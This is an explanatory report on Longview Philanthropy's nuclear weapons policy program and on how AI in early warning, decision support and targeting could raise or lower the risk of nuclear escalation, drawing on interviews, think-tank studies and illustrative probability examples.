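# Longview Philanthropy's nuclear program and its work on AI, nuclear command and control, and escalation

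## What is Longview's nuclear program, and how did AI become part of it?

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly those from advanced AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Its staff look for promising projects, investigate them, and monitor them after they are funded. Some donors give through their own foundations or donor-advised funds. Money also comes from pooled funds, including the Frontier AI Fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel manage the nuclear fund. According to *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Longview's overview of the program, they concentrate on the most extreme risks, meaning a nuclear war that involves the United States, Russia and China.

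### Some nuclear concepts

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The early-warning part detects missile launches, mainly through satellites and radar. In *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, an autumn 2022 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Robichaud said the system has to establish whether the country is under attack and by what. He said it then has to get that information to the decision-maker (in the United States, the president) fast and securely enough to leave time for a good decision.

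A country has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. When rivals both have this capability, neither gains much by striking first. Strategists call it strategic stability when no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons.

A weapon can upset this balance even if no one fires it. Suppose one state acquires stealthy, precise missiles with a short flight time, and a targeting system that can find its rival's launchers. The rival now has to worry that its arsenal would not survive a first strike. Robichaud said it might respond by building more weapons, delegating the authority to use them, or shortening its own decision-making. Building more weapons feeds an arms race, and the other two responses leave less chance of catching a mistake. He applied the same logic to missile defense, since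 a state with good defenses might hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. However, he thought current US defenses were too limited to threaten the Russian or Chinese arsenals.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows more severe, possibly to the point of nuclear use, through steps that nobody meant to have that effect. Robichaud's example was the cruise missile, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A defender who sees a launch cannot tell which kind of warhead the missile carries or where it is going, so a conventional strike could look like the start of a nuclear attack on the country's leaders. AI is relevant because it can help detect a launch, find a hidden launcher, or sort information for a leader who has minutes to decide.

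### MacArthur's exit and the early budget

Longview entered the nuclear field because the field's largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, was leaving. MacArthur spent $100 million on nuclear issues between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It ran the work as a "Big Bet", its name for a time-limited program with a very ambitious target, which here was to eliminate stockpiles of material that states could use in weapons. The consultancy ORS Impact evaluated the program in 2020 and found that grantees had done a good deal to reduce nuclear risk, but it saw no clear path to a strengthened nuclear regime by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. MacArthur gave the lack of such a path as its reason for stopping.

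Robichaud found the decision curious. He thought the board ended the program because it did not fit the Big Bet framework, not because the work was failing, which is compatible with MacArthur's own account. He praised the foundation's generosity but argued that big bets are a poor fit for nuclear policy because success depends so heavily on governments. The foundation made the decision at the end of 2020 but spent a further $30 million on closing grants from 2021 to 2023, so some sources date the exit to 2020 and others to 2023.

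This left a large gap. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (Kit, 2022), the post in which a Longview employee announced the program, says MacArthur had provided roughly half of the field's funding and cites two estimates. The Peace and Security Funding Index, which tracks foundation grants, put MacArthur's share at 54% of $51.9 million in 2018, or about $28 million. ORS Impact put it at 45% of $81 million, or about $36 million.

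Both sums look high as a yearly average. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022), which uses data from a funders' network, puts MacArthur's average at about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, out of roughly $47 million, which is closer to a third than a half. MacArthur's own figure of $100 million over six years works out to about $17 million a year, which is closer to Toma's average than to either sum. The 54% figure covers a single year, when MacArthur may have given more than usual. By any of these estimates, the loss was severe for such a small field, and Longview says other funders never fully replaced the money.

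Longview dates the program's launch to December 2021, when it began to consider concrete grants, and announced the program on 15 March 2022. The first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington policy organization. Most of it paid for developing and promoting policies on military posture and procurement that would make a conflict less likely to become nuclear. Smaller parts paid for a fellowship for new nuclear specialists and a pilot project on calculating the effects of nuclear weapons in ways that more experts would accept. Kit liked the Council's focus on conflicts between the largest nuclear powers, its concrete proposals and its contacts in US and international security circles.

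The post gave a guide figure of up to $10 million "initially" for later grants, with no fixed budget and room to grow if the opportunities were good enough. Toma read this as about $10 million a year and based a forecast of the field's shortfall on it, but the post does not describe the figure as annual. A second, smaller source of money came in April 2022, when Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 over two years for Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking (*Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*, 2022).

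In December 2022 Longview added a note to the post saying that the amount, originally $10 million, was now "to be determined as we seek new funders for this work". Longview gave no reason in the note. A month earlier, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had gone bankrupt, and its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had collapsed too. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund had given Longview $15 million. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, Ruhl (2023) noted that one of the Future Fund's largest grants was partly for nuclear grantmaking. Ruhl did not name the recipient there and called the effect of the collapse on that grantmaking uncertain.

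*Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (Todd, 2024) states directly that the Future Fund was going to supply about $10 million a year and that the collapse of FTX prevented it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that Longview's program had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023 and less than $1 million on hand in May 2024. He added that Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap because it had raised its bar for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity. Todd was appealing for donors to the nuclear fund and cited no document for the FTX claim. The timing and the other reports are consistent with the claim, but Longview's own note does not settle it.

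The program has since recovered. In April 2025 it joined several other funders in a consortium with up to $10.2 million in launch money, as Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) reported. Longview supplied only part of that sum. By the second half of 2026 Longview counted four full-time nuclear grantmakers and more than 50 grants.

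### The staff

Robichaud had worked on global security since 2001, including at the Century Foundation and the Global Security Institute, and he led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade. Kit ranked that program second in size only to MacArthur's. He left Carnegie in August 2021. Later that year, the transcript of *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global* (Rohlfing, 2021) listed him as an adviser to Longview, and he joined full-time in September 2022. He brought knowledge of the grantees and a historical perspective on what philanthropy can do when governments are not talking. One of his favorite examples is the foundation-funded contact between American and Soviet scientists in the 1980s, which helped lead to the US program for securing nuclear material after the Soviet Union broke up.

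The launch post advertised for a co-lead with complementary skills. It expressed special interest in people from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, and asked for a grasp of longtermism, the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. It did not ask for expertise in AI, but Gentzel brought some. He had been a director of research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US body that advised Congress and the president. He had also done policy research with OpenAI and worked as an analyst in the Defense Department's Innovation Steering Group. Longview Philanthropy's *Matthew Gentzel* describes his earlier focus as the effect of AI on influence operations, nuclear strategy and cyber attacks.

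Influence operations are organized, often covert, attempts to sway what a population or its leaders believe. They can matter in a nuclear crisis because leaders act on what they believe is happening. Gentzel co-wrote an OpenAI paper on how people might misuse language models for disinformation campaigns and how to reduce that risk. The podcast episode *Nuclear Security and Policy with Matthew Gentzel* lists the paper among its resources. *Matthew Gentzel*, an undated profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, says his grantmaking portfolio covers AI-enabled targeting and information manipulation. It says his work also looks at how perceptions of future AI affect escalation control today.

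Despite his AI background, he did not treat every nuclear question as an AI question. His 2023 review of Ruhl's guide recommended training experts who could see past ideology, bureaucratic incentives and state secrecy, and did not mention AI. Longview has since hired at least one more person with a background in both subjects, Maximilian Hoell, who formerly researched nuclear deterrence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He was in the first cohort of a program on AI and nuclear policy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Maximilian Hoell*.

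### AI in the program's stated priorities

The March 2022 post doesn't mention AI, though it says nuclear weapons "interact with, and could exacerbate, other existential risks". Three months later, Toma credited Robichaud with a similar idea, that a nuclear war could amplify the dangers of other technologies even if it did not directly threaten extinction. Toma added that frightened governments might rely on AI after such a war in ways that made misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) more dangerous. It is unclear whether that example came from Robichaud or Toma. Either way, the concern was that nuclear war could make AI more dangerous, which is roughly the reverse of the program's later concern.

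By autumn 2022 Robichaud regarded AI as an important open topic, but it was a small part of his account of the strategy and not yet a separate part of the program's plans. He wanted to pay for research into what now drives nuclear risk, for new approaches to arms control, for limits on the most dangerous weapons, for unofficial talks between rival powers and for a change in public attitudes to nuclear weapons. He brought up AI when discussing early warning, where he expected militaries to adopt it and worried about its reliability. Near the end, when the interviewer asked for one or two specific research projects that a listener could take up, he suggested studying how states will build AI into nuclear weapons and the decision-making around them.

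The fund's public description took longer to change. Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a page on a donation platform that carries text from Longview, gives the fund four aims:

- to oppose destabilizing weapons systems
- to prevent an arms race
- to mitigate unintended escalation
- to build a shared understanding of the new risks

None of the four aims mentions AI. AI comes up further down the page, in a paragraph on new technologies, after faster and more accurate weapons and the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems. Longview writes there only that AI "could further complicate the decision making". The page is undated, but a copy from April 2024 has the sentence on AI but not the four aims, and a copy from March 2026 has both, so Longview must have added the aims between those dates.

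The fund's own page, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, is quite different. Its current wording dates from after May 2026, since it refers to a call for proposals that month as past, and was online by 26 November 2026. The first focus area listed is "Future-proofing nuclear deterrence", which covers AI-enabled targeting, space-based capabilities and advanced missile defense. The fund promises to analyze how these affect escalation risk, strategic stability and the command of nuclear forces, and it emphasizes only AI among the three, "with particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection". The program overview, also from after May 2026, gives as one reason for acting now that militaries are adopting "transformative AI" faster than anyone is developing norms to govern it.

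The shift is real, but AI does not have a focus area to itself. The next one on the list is competition between the major nuclear powers after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, and its description does not mention AI. The date of the change is uncertain, because the donation platform may have kept an old text after Longview had moved on, and the funders' consortium was already naming AI among its likely topics in April 2025. None of these documents explains why the emphasis changed. Gentzel's arrival and the progress of AI are both plausible reasons. Grants are a better guide than web pages to when Longview began acting on its interest in AI, and it has backed work at the Institute for Security and Technology on the integration of AI into NC3.

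## How could AI in command and control make nuclear war more or less likely?

In his autumn 2022 interview with Hear This Idea, Robichaud said a weapon system is dangerous if it leaves leaders less time to decide, requires them to delegate launch authority ("more fingers on the button"), leaves an adversary unsure whether a weapon is nuclear, or threatens the adversary's arsenal. He was talking about missiles and missile defenses, but the same criteria apply to software. AI that finds hidden launchers would threaten an arsenal. AI inside a state's own command system mostly affects decision time and launch authority, since it could give leaders more or less time and could take over part of their judgment.

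### How a warning reaches a leader

In the United States a warning passes through roughly five stages, and AI could enter at any of them:

1. Satellites pick up the heat of a launch, and radar later tracks whatever is in flight. AI could separate missiles from noise.
2. Operators combine the data and judge whether an attack is under way, how large it is and where it is heading. AI could merge the sources faster than people can.
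3. Senior officers brief the president. AI could draft the briefing or summarize intelligence about the adversary's intentions.
4. The president picks one of several prepared options, or waits. AI could rank the options or predict how the adversary would respond.
5. Military staff transmit the order and crews carry it out. AI could route the messages or, in the extreme case, issue the order itself.

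The time to verify an attack and weigh a response has traditionally been about 15 to 30 minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). AI also has uses outside this process, such as weapons research and predictive maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable whose participants thought that using AI for research might carry less risk, but that using it for decision support could carry extreme risk.

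Experts disagree about how much AI is already in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Attendees at an earlier workshop of the Federation of American Scientists (2025) understood it to be in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signals processing. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. They may disagree partly because they define "AI" and "direct" integration differently. Shanahan did think that AI would almost certainly enter neighboring systems, such as conventional weapons and intelligence networks, and influence nuclear decisions from there.

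### Would AI make early warning better?

Robichaud thought in 2022 that the integration of AI into nuclear command and control had already begun and would continue "whether we try to prevent it or not". He said warning would become more reliable if militaries did it well. He saw plenty of room for improvement in the US system. The United States has added new radars, satellites and computers on top of old ones, and has traded reliability against cost, speed of deployment and usefulness in conventional war. The Russian and Chinese systems worried him more, because outsiders know so little about them. He wanted the US to understand those systems' limitations so it could avoid actions that might confuse them.

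Robichaud worried that AI is not transparent and works less well where training data are scarce. The interviewer described a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs but had really learned to recognize cloudy days. The interviewer cautioned that the story is partly an urban myth, but said this kind of failure does happen. Robichaud replied that such flaws are tolerable when engineers can test a system, find the fault and fix it, but a nuclear warning system's first failure might be catastrophic. He also expected AI to be "really seductive", because militaries that use it everywhere else will come to rely on it in nuclear command and control too.

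His later remarks are harder to establish. Harris (2023), in *The Doomsday Machine*, lists AI and cyber vulnerabilities among the topics of his podcast conversation with Robichaud. A machine-written summary of the episode, Summify's *The Doomsday Machine*, mentions a "slippery slope" from using AI for decision support to delegating nuclear decisions to algorithms. The summary does not make clear who raised this, so it is weak evidence of Robichaud's view.

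The most common argument that AI could be stabilizing is that it could give leaders more time to decide. As a speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) explained it, algorithms process information faster than people do, so they could give earlier warning of an attack, and leaders with more time make better choices. The speaker called this by far the minority view.

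The argument depends on the leader getting the minutes that the software saves. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to humans. If both sides use AI to act faster, their leaders could have less time than before. One panelist at the 2026 roundtable thought some delay was useful because diplomacy and other human channels slow a crisis down and restrain the people in it.

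### How much is an alert worth?

Reliability is harder to judge than speed. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack at regular intervals, and the chance of an attack in any one interval is one in a million. The system detects 99% of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 intervals when there is no attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alert is real:

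(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Because attacks are so rare, this system would produce about one correct alert and 1,000 false ones over a million intervals. The chance that an alert is real would be about 0.1%, and raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change it. If AI made false alarms 100 times rarer, there would be about ten false alerts for each correct one, and the chance that an alert is real would rise to about 9%.

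The chance that an alert is real also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, they might put that likelihood at one in 1,000. An alert from the original system would then have about a 50% chance of being real, even though the system would be no more accurate. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when it is also most dangerous.

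The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, at a tense point in the Cold War, when Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was an error and reported a malfunction, partly because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning. Petrov's job was to pass warnings on, and his superiors might have doubted this one too, so popular accounts, which often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, may overstate his role.

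AI could have helped or hurt in that situation. A model with the right training might have recognized the reflections and never raised the alarm. If its training data had contained nothing similar, it might have made the same mistake with high confidence. Petrov could also see that the warning looked odd. An officer who received only a finished assessment from an AI system might have had less reason to doubt it.

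Nobody can measure the rates for a real system as precisely as in the example. No country has suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers can't calculate a detection rate from past attacks. They can simulate attacks, but they learn only how the system handles the attacks they thought of.

Engineers can count false alarms, but confirming that they are rare takes a very long time. Suppose a system makes one check a day. To be 95% confident that it gives fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 checks, engineers would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, or roughly 820 years. More frequent checks would shorten the wait, but a peacetime record without false alarms would still be a poor guide to how the system would perform in a crisis, when forces move in unusual ways and an adversary may be trying to fool the sensors.

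The usual substitute for missing data is synthetic data, which algorithms generate to imitate events that have not happened. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) write that AI would need such data to improve attack warning. One of the 32 experts they interviewed urged great care in using synthetic data for something so consequential. The study also suggests a "multi-model rule", which would combine the output of several distinct models to guard against the errors of any one.

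In the illustrative example, a second model with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both would give a false alarm in only one in a million intervals, and an alert from both would have about a 50% chance of being real. But two models trained on the same synthetic data might make the same mistakes, and if they always did, the second would add nothing.

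### Misleading the people who decide

Leaders can also misjudge the wider situation even when sensors work perfectly. In text it supplied to Giving What We Can, Longview warns of a "digital fog of war", in which leaders who are unsure what is happening may conclude that they must act before the other side does. Longview treats AI as only one of the causes, and does not explain in that text how AI would create this confusion. It adds that technological change is not inherently destabilizing, but needs better management to avoid false alarms and inadvertent escalation.

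In his research agenda for prospective MATS fellows, Gentzel asks how best to counter "AI-enabled manipulation of strategic decision-making", which decision processes matter most, and what threatens them. He also asks how to keep decisions sound as institutions defer to AI judgment. This second problem could arise without an adversary, because staff could get out of the habit of checking the software's output. Gentzel does not estimate how likely or serious either problem is.

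Some of the NTI study's interviewees feared that an adversary could use AI and other tools to attack the president's sources of information before or during a crisis. False information might provoke a mistaken retaliation, or it might make the president doubt reports of a real attack or the readiness and loyalty of US forces. The methods they discussed included deepfakes of trusted people, corrupted data and attacks on sensors. An adversary could also use commercial data to identify large numbers of people in the nuclear forces and send each of them messages designed to deceive or distract.

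These mechanisms are plausible, but the study relies on interviews and does not show that anyone has manipulated a nuclear decision in this way. There is some evidence that leaders fall for fakes in less serious settings. The AI Frontiers essay notes that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. In a nuclear crisis, a president would have secure channels and expert advisers, which should make crude fakes less effective. It is less clear how much these safeguards would help if corrupted data had already reached the advisers.

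### Is a human in the loop enough?

The common remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", so that a person must authorize any use of nuclear weapons. NTI's science and technology advisers worried that this "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because AI can undermine the information on which the human relies. That worry prompted the study by Shaw and colleagues, who stress that their report is not a consensus document. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, goes further in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calling the principle insufficient and pointing out that the nuclear states have not agreed on any definitions, rules or means of accountability.

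One concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, which gets worse under stress and time pressure. Another is that decision-makers may not know AI was involved. Shanahan worries that an analyst could use a language model for a non-nuclear purpose and that the output could end up unlabeled in a nuclear assessment. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. One of NTI's interviewees said that a detailed, polished briefing could lead a president to assume that subordinates had already applied their own judgment to it.

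These objections suggest that human control works only if the human can check the machine's output against independent information before time runs out. Attendees at the Federation of American Scientists workshop were similarly less concerned about AI outputs that people could validate without time pressure than about outputs that nobody could validate and that were designed for rapid decisions.

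The AI Frontiers essay argues the opposite, at least about launch decisions, which it says no government is likely to hand to a machine. It reasons that engineers have not learned to make AI robust against deliberate deception, and that no data exist on fighting a nuclear war. It adds that delegating these decisions would do elected leaders serious political damage, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up power. It also argues that militaries have little need for AI here, since nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

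This is a strong case against the scenario of an AI launching missiles on its own authority, though the Chinese evidence covers only published requests. A partial exception is Perimeter, a Soviet system that could send launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, but even then a small crew in a bunker had to act. The essay is less convincing when it says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice, because a leader cannot resist advice without knowing where it came from. It accepts that AI could cause miscalculation through deception and error, which is close to what Robichaud and Gentzel worry about. Robichaud saw the lack of data as a danger in systems that militaries were already adopting, whereas the essay treats it as a reason not to trust AI with the launch decision.

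Some experts want much more AI in nuclear command but oppose automated launch. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire said the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where Gentzel once worked, had recommended restrictions only on decisions to use nuclear weapons. People sometimes shorten this to "no AI in NC3", which McGuire called "profoundly wrong". He thought AI had to be used throughout the system and would bring great benefits.

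### The 2024 Biden-Xi understanding

The main US-Chinese statement on the subject has the same narrow focus. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. The statement is not binding, and one speaker in the ChinaTalk discussion would not call it an agreement, only a sign that the two countries had the same intent. The speaker added that checking compliance would require learning how each military uses AI, which both keep secret.

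Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still considers the statement helpful, because it eased fears of automated launch and showed that major powers could agree on something in this area. The AI Frontiers essay, however, argues that agreement was easy because neither leader would ever have considered delegating the decision. Both views can be true, but the statement does not cover the warnings and briefings that lead up to a decision. France, Britain and the United States had gone further in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations. As Shanahan notes, they promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, although they did not mention AI.

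The position under Donald Trump is less clear. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers military decisions in general, but being "involved" in a decision may require less than controlling it. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is uncertain whether they see it as renewing the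 nuclear commitment.

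## Could AI-enabled targeting, or fear of a rival's AI, cause escalation?

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war even if a state keeps it out of its own command system. A rival might use AI to find hidden missiles, or leaders might only fear that a rival is about to. Both possibilities appear in the research agenda that Gentzel set for prospective MATS fellows. He asks how far strategy should shift in response to AI-enabled targeting, missile defense and "non-nuclear strategic weapons", such as drone swarms and large numbers of hypersonic missiles. He also asks what the largest reducible escalation risks between great powers are, and suggests "perceived or actual capability jumps" as one. In another, undated version of the agenda, he puts escalation from states' perceptions of AI first. According to his profile there, roughly half of his grantmaking budget goes to nuclear risks from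 AI and other emerging technologies.

Gentzel thinks these questions are worth funding, but the agenda does not answer them. *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, an essay he wrote with Matthew Southey for The Latecomer, comes closer. It discusses what happens if AI and better sensors reveal exactly where a target is. Militaries have traditionally needed nuclear weapons to destroy mobile or hardened targets, partly because a large blast makes up for not knowing the precise location. With better information, a conventional missile might be enough. Gentzel and Southey think this could let states threaten what enemy leaders value while endangering far fewer civilians.

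They also warn that a state that fears losing its arsenal or its leaders to a surprise attack has a "use it or lose it" incentive to fire first. In a related paper for the think tank CSIS, Gentzel writes that precision weapons might eventually sustain deterrence with war plans hundreds to thousands of times less destructive than the alternatives, but that the transition "could be fraught with peril".

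### Finding launchers and submarines

An attack on an adversary's nuclear weapons, which strategists call counterforce, is hardest against weapons that move. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and several nuclear states keep missiles on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours how AI might help find these trucks and submarines.

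Truck-mounted launchers are the easier case. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Engineers could train a model to recognize launchers from photographs (China parades many of them through Beijing) and from known details such as their weight and speed. Most unclassified studies assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, so even a model that only narrowed that area would reduce the number of warheads needed per launcher. The defender could respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, using decoy trucks and moving launchers under cloud cover. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites.

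Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar. Searchers rely mostly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and which modern submarines barely produce. AI could combine faint sonar signals with readings from magnetic sensors, which can detect a steel hull, and satellite radar, which might pick up a wake. Underwater drones could add more data, but covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and most can't stay out for long. The defender could also confuse the search by playing recorded submarine sounds underwater.

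Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Some caution about that forecast is warranted because the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

### How accurate would an attack have to be?

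As a hypothetical example, suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers would survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At 99% per launcher, the average falls to one survivor, but the chance that none survives is still only about 37%. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% per launcher to have a 95% chance of destroying them all.

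The failures to find launchers may not be independent, because all the launchers might use the same camouflage and the attacker might rely on one model to find them. In an extreme case, the model has a 95% chance of finding every launcher and a 5% chance of missing them all. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives is now 95%. The attacker also has a 5% chance of facing the whole force, which was practically impossible when the failures were independent.

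Correlated failures therefore make it more likely that a strike destroys every weapon, for the same average result, but they also make a bad outcome much worse for the attacker. The attacker would struggle to know how correlated the failures are, since nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's arsenal. A defender can reduce the danger by keeping different kinds of forces, because a breakthrough that exposes every truck is unlikely to expose every submarine at the same time.

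There is disagreement over how much five surviving launchers matter. Winter-Levy said the dominant academic view is that even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90% achieves little. But US policy has long favored "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. If limiting damage matters, AI could be militarily valuable well before it made a perfect strike possible, and a rival would have reason to worry sooner.

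### Could AI help the side that is hiding?

*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), written in response to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, argued that better information technology could favor the hider at least as much as the searcher. Much of the alarm about targeting assumes that it favors the searcher.

Geist and Blumenthal start from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and both improve through the contest. A military could use the technique to produce false sensor signatures of missile launchers. It could also arrange decoys, fake radio traffic and real equipment into scenes that make no sense to people or machines. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner for such deceptions a "fog of war machine". The hider has an advantage in building one because it has complete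 data on its own forces, while the searcher has to train on data that are noisy, incomplete and possibly faked.

Another weakness of the searcher's software is that, to track many targets with many sensors, it has to combine the data using approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers even when the data are good. An adversary who understood the approximations could exploit them. Relying on approximations is also one way failures could become correlated, because a single mistaken assumption might cause the software to misplace many launchers at once.

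Edward Geist later developed the argument in a book and concluded that some of these tracking problems are computationally intractable, so no computer could solve them. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. It seems safer to claim only that even a very capable AI cannot recover information its sensors never collected.

Gentzel and Southey suggest that AI could help arms reduction, because a country that could reliably conceal its nuclear forces might need fewer of them. They add that the country could still feel pressure to build more if it feared its rival might outsmart the algorithm. Geist and Blumenthal also expected better deception to make states more anxious, since neither side could judge the military balance or trust the other's attempts at openness.

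### Why a state might fight before its rival gets stronger

Gentzel's agenda refers to a classic argument from political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

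Suppose two states contest a prize worth 1, and war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each. One state has a 50% chance of winning today, but this will fall to 20% once its rival has better AI. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state. Later, the rival could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would reject any settlement that gave it less, leaving at most 0.3 for the declining state. The rival might promise it 0.4 to prevent a war today, but nobody could enforce the promise afterward.

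The declining state fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In Fearon's full model, unlike in this example, the rising state can make concessions before the balance shifts, so war becomes rational only if the expected decline is large compared with the losses from fighting. The rising state may also have reason to limit its own new strength, if it can do so reliably.

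But if nuclear retaliation raised the losses from war to 0.6, fighting now would be worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the declining state would do better to surrender the whole prize. If its leaders thought retaliation was possible but not certain, they would gain from fighting only if they put the chance of it below 20%, assuming the later settlement is still worth 0.3. Fear of a rival's AI is therefore most dangerous when leaders also believe they can avoid retaliation.

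Fear of a rival's AI could cause escalation even if the AI is less capable than feared. States have reasons to exaggerate some capabilities and hide others, so a rival could not easily prove that it had made no breakthrough. Fearon describes how Russia underestimated Japan before their war of 1904. Japan could not correct the mistake by saying its army was good, because Russia would not have believed it, and revealing its plans would have spoiled them.

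AI-enabled targeting could create another problem by rewarding whoever strikes first. In Fearon's model, if war costs each side 0.1, no settlement is stable once attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. He doubted that this happens in such a pure form. He found that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that one side would always want to attack whatever they agreed. He thought first-strike advantages and shifts in power mostly made other causes of war worse. German leaders' fear of Russia's growing power, for instance, made them more willing to risk war, but probably did not cause it by itself.

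### Would deterrence survive?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. An attacker would have to find submarines, trucks and silos all at once, with almost no room for error and no way to test the plan. Defenders can respond without advanced AI. Lalwani also doubted that a president would simply believe a system's output showing where all of China's weapons were. In their view, a state that kept its second-strike capability could still resist coercion by a much richer rival, as North Korea does.

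Thirty years after his original paper, Fearon reached a similar conclusion in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. Fearon argued that even a perfect missile shield would not end a state's vulnerability to nuclear attack, because a threatened rival could smuggle weapons into its territory or send them by underwater drone. Longview is a listed donor to the RAND initiative that co-commissioned the collection, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

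The main weakness in this argument is that AI might improve faster than states can adapt. Winter-Levy accepted that there could then be dangerous periods when an arsenal was exposed. Rivals would see a new network of ocean sensors and have time to respond, but they might not see a better model for analyzing data that a state already collects. He thought political and institutional delays would still slow the attacker down, but could not say for how long.

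In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Fearon thought a premeditated first strike unlikely and worried more about each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis. Together these arguments make a good case that a disarming strike would be a terrible gamble, but they offer less reassurance that frightened leaders would see it that way.

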